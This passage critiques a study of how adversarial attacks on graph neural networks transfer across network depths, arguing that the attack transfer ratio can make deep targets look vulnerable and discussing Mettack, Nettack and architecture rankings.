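But the ATR can make large targets look vulnerable when they are not. Suppose an attack made on the two-layer network reduces every target to 60% accuracy, one made on the three-layer network reduces every target to 63%, and one made on the four-layer network reduces every target to 66%. All three targets are then equally vulnerable to any given attack. The ATRs would be:

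| Source | Two-layer target | Three-layer target | Four-layer target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 0 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Three layers | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Four layers | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

These invented accuracies reproduce the whole reported pattern. The four-layer target has the lowest values only because the attack made for it, with which the other attacks are compared, is weak. The pattern is therefore evidence that attacks made on shallow networks are stronger, but not that deep targets are easier to fool.

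This result may reflect a weak attack on the deep network rather than a difference in transfer. A negative ATR means that an attack made on the shallow source harmed the deep target more than the deep network's own attack did. The deep network's own attack was therefore far from the best one available, even against that network. Mettack, one of the methods in the study, computes how changing each link would affect a network after training, and this calculation may become less reliable as layers are added. Deep graph networks could then be poor sources because the attack works badly on the source itself, as it does for deep image networks under a one-step attack.

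The ATR also explains an apparent contradiction in the study's advice. Wu, Cui and colleagues found that deeper networks withstood attacks better when they had more training data, and they recommend larger models where data are plentiful. When the amount of data was fixed on Cora, a third citation network, accuracy under Mettack rose with depth and then fell. A deep network that resists its own attack well has a high accuracy in the denominator of the ATR. This lowers its ATR and makes it look more exposed to transfer, even though its accuracy after a transferred attack could still be higher than a shallow network's.

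The 2024 version calculated the ATR from accuracies averaged over several attack methods. Nettack makes its changes on a two-layer GCN with the nonlinear steps removed, and another method changes links at random without using a source. As the paper describes them, neither attack depends on the depth of the source, so including them in the average could hide part of any real effect.

The revision also reversed the study's ranking of architectures. In the 2024 version, ordinary GCNs were the best sources, and graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, were the most vulnerable targets. In the revision, which tested more architectures and used only Mettack for this comparison, graph attention networks were the best sources and among the hardest targets. The depth pattern held in both versions, but the ranking of architectures evidently depended on the choice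 of attacks and models.

Parameter count is unlikely to explain the graph results if the networks had a common hidden-layer size, such as 16 units. At that size, a two-layer GCN on Cora has about 23,000 weights, almost all of them in the first layer, because each paper has 1,433 word features. Another hidden layer would add only 256 weights. The transformers gained parameters almost in proportion to their depth, so their results could reflect either depth or parameter count.
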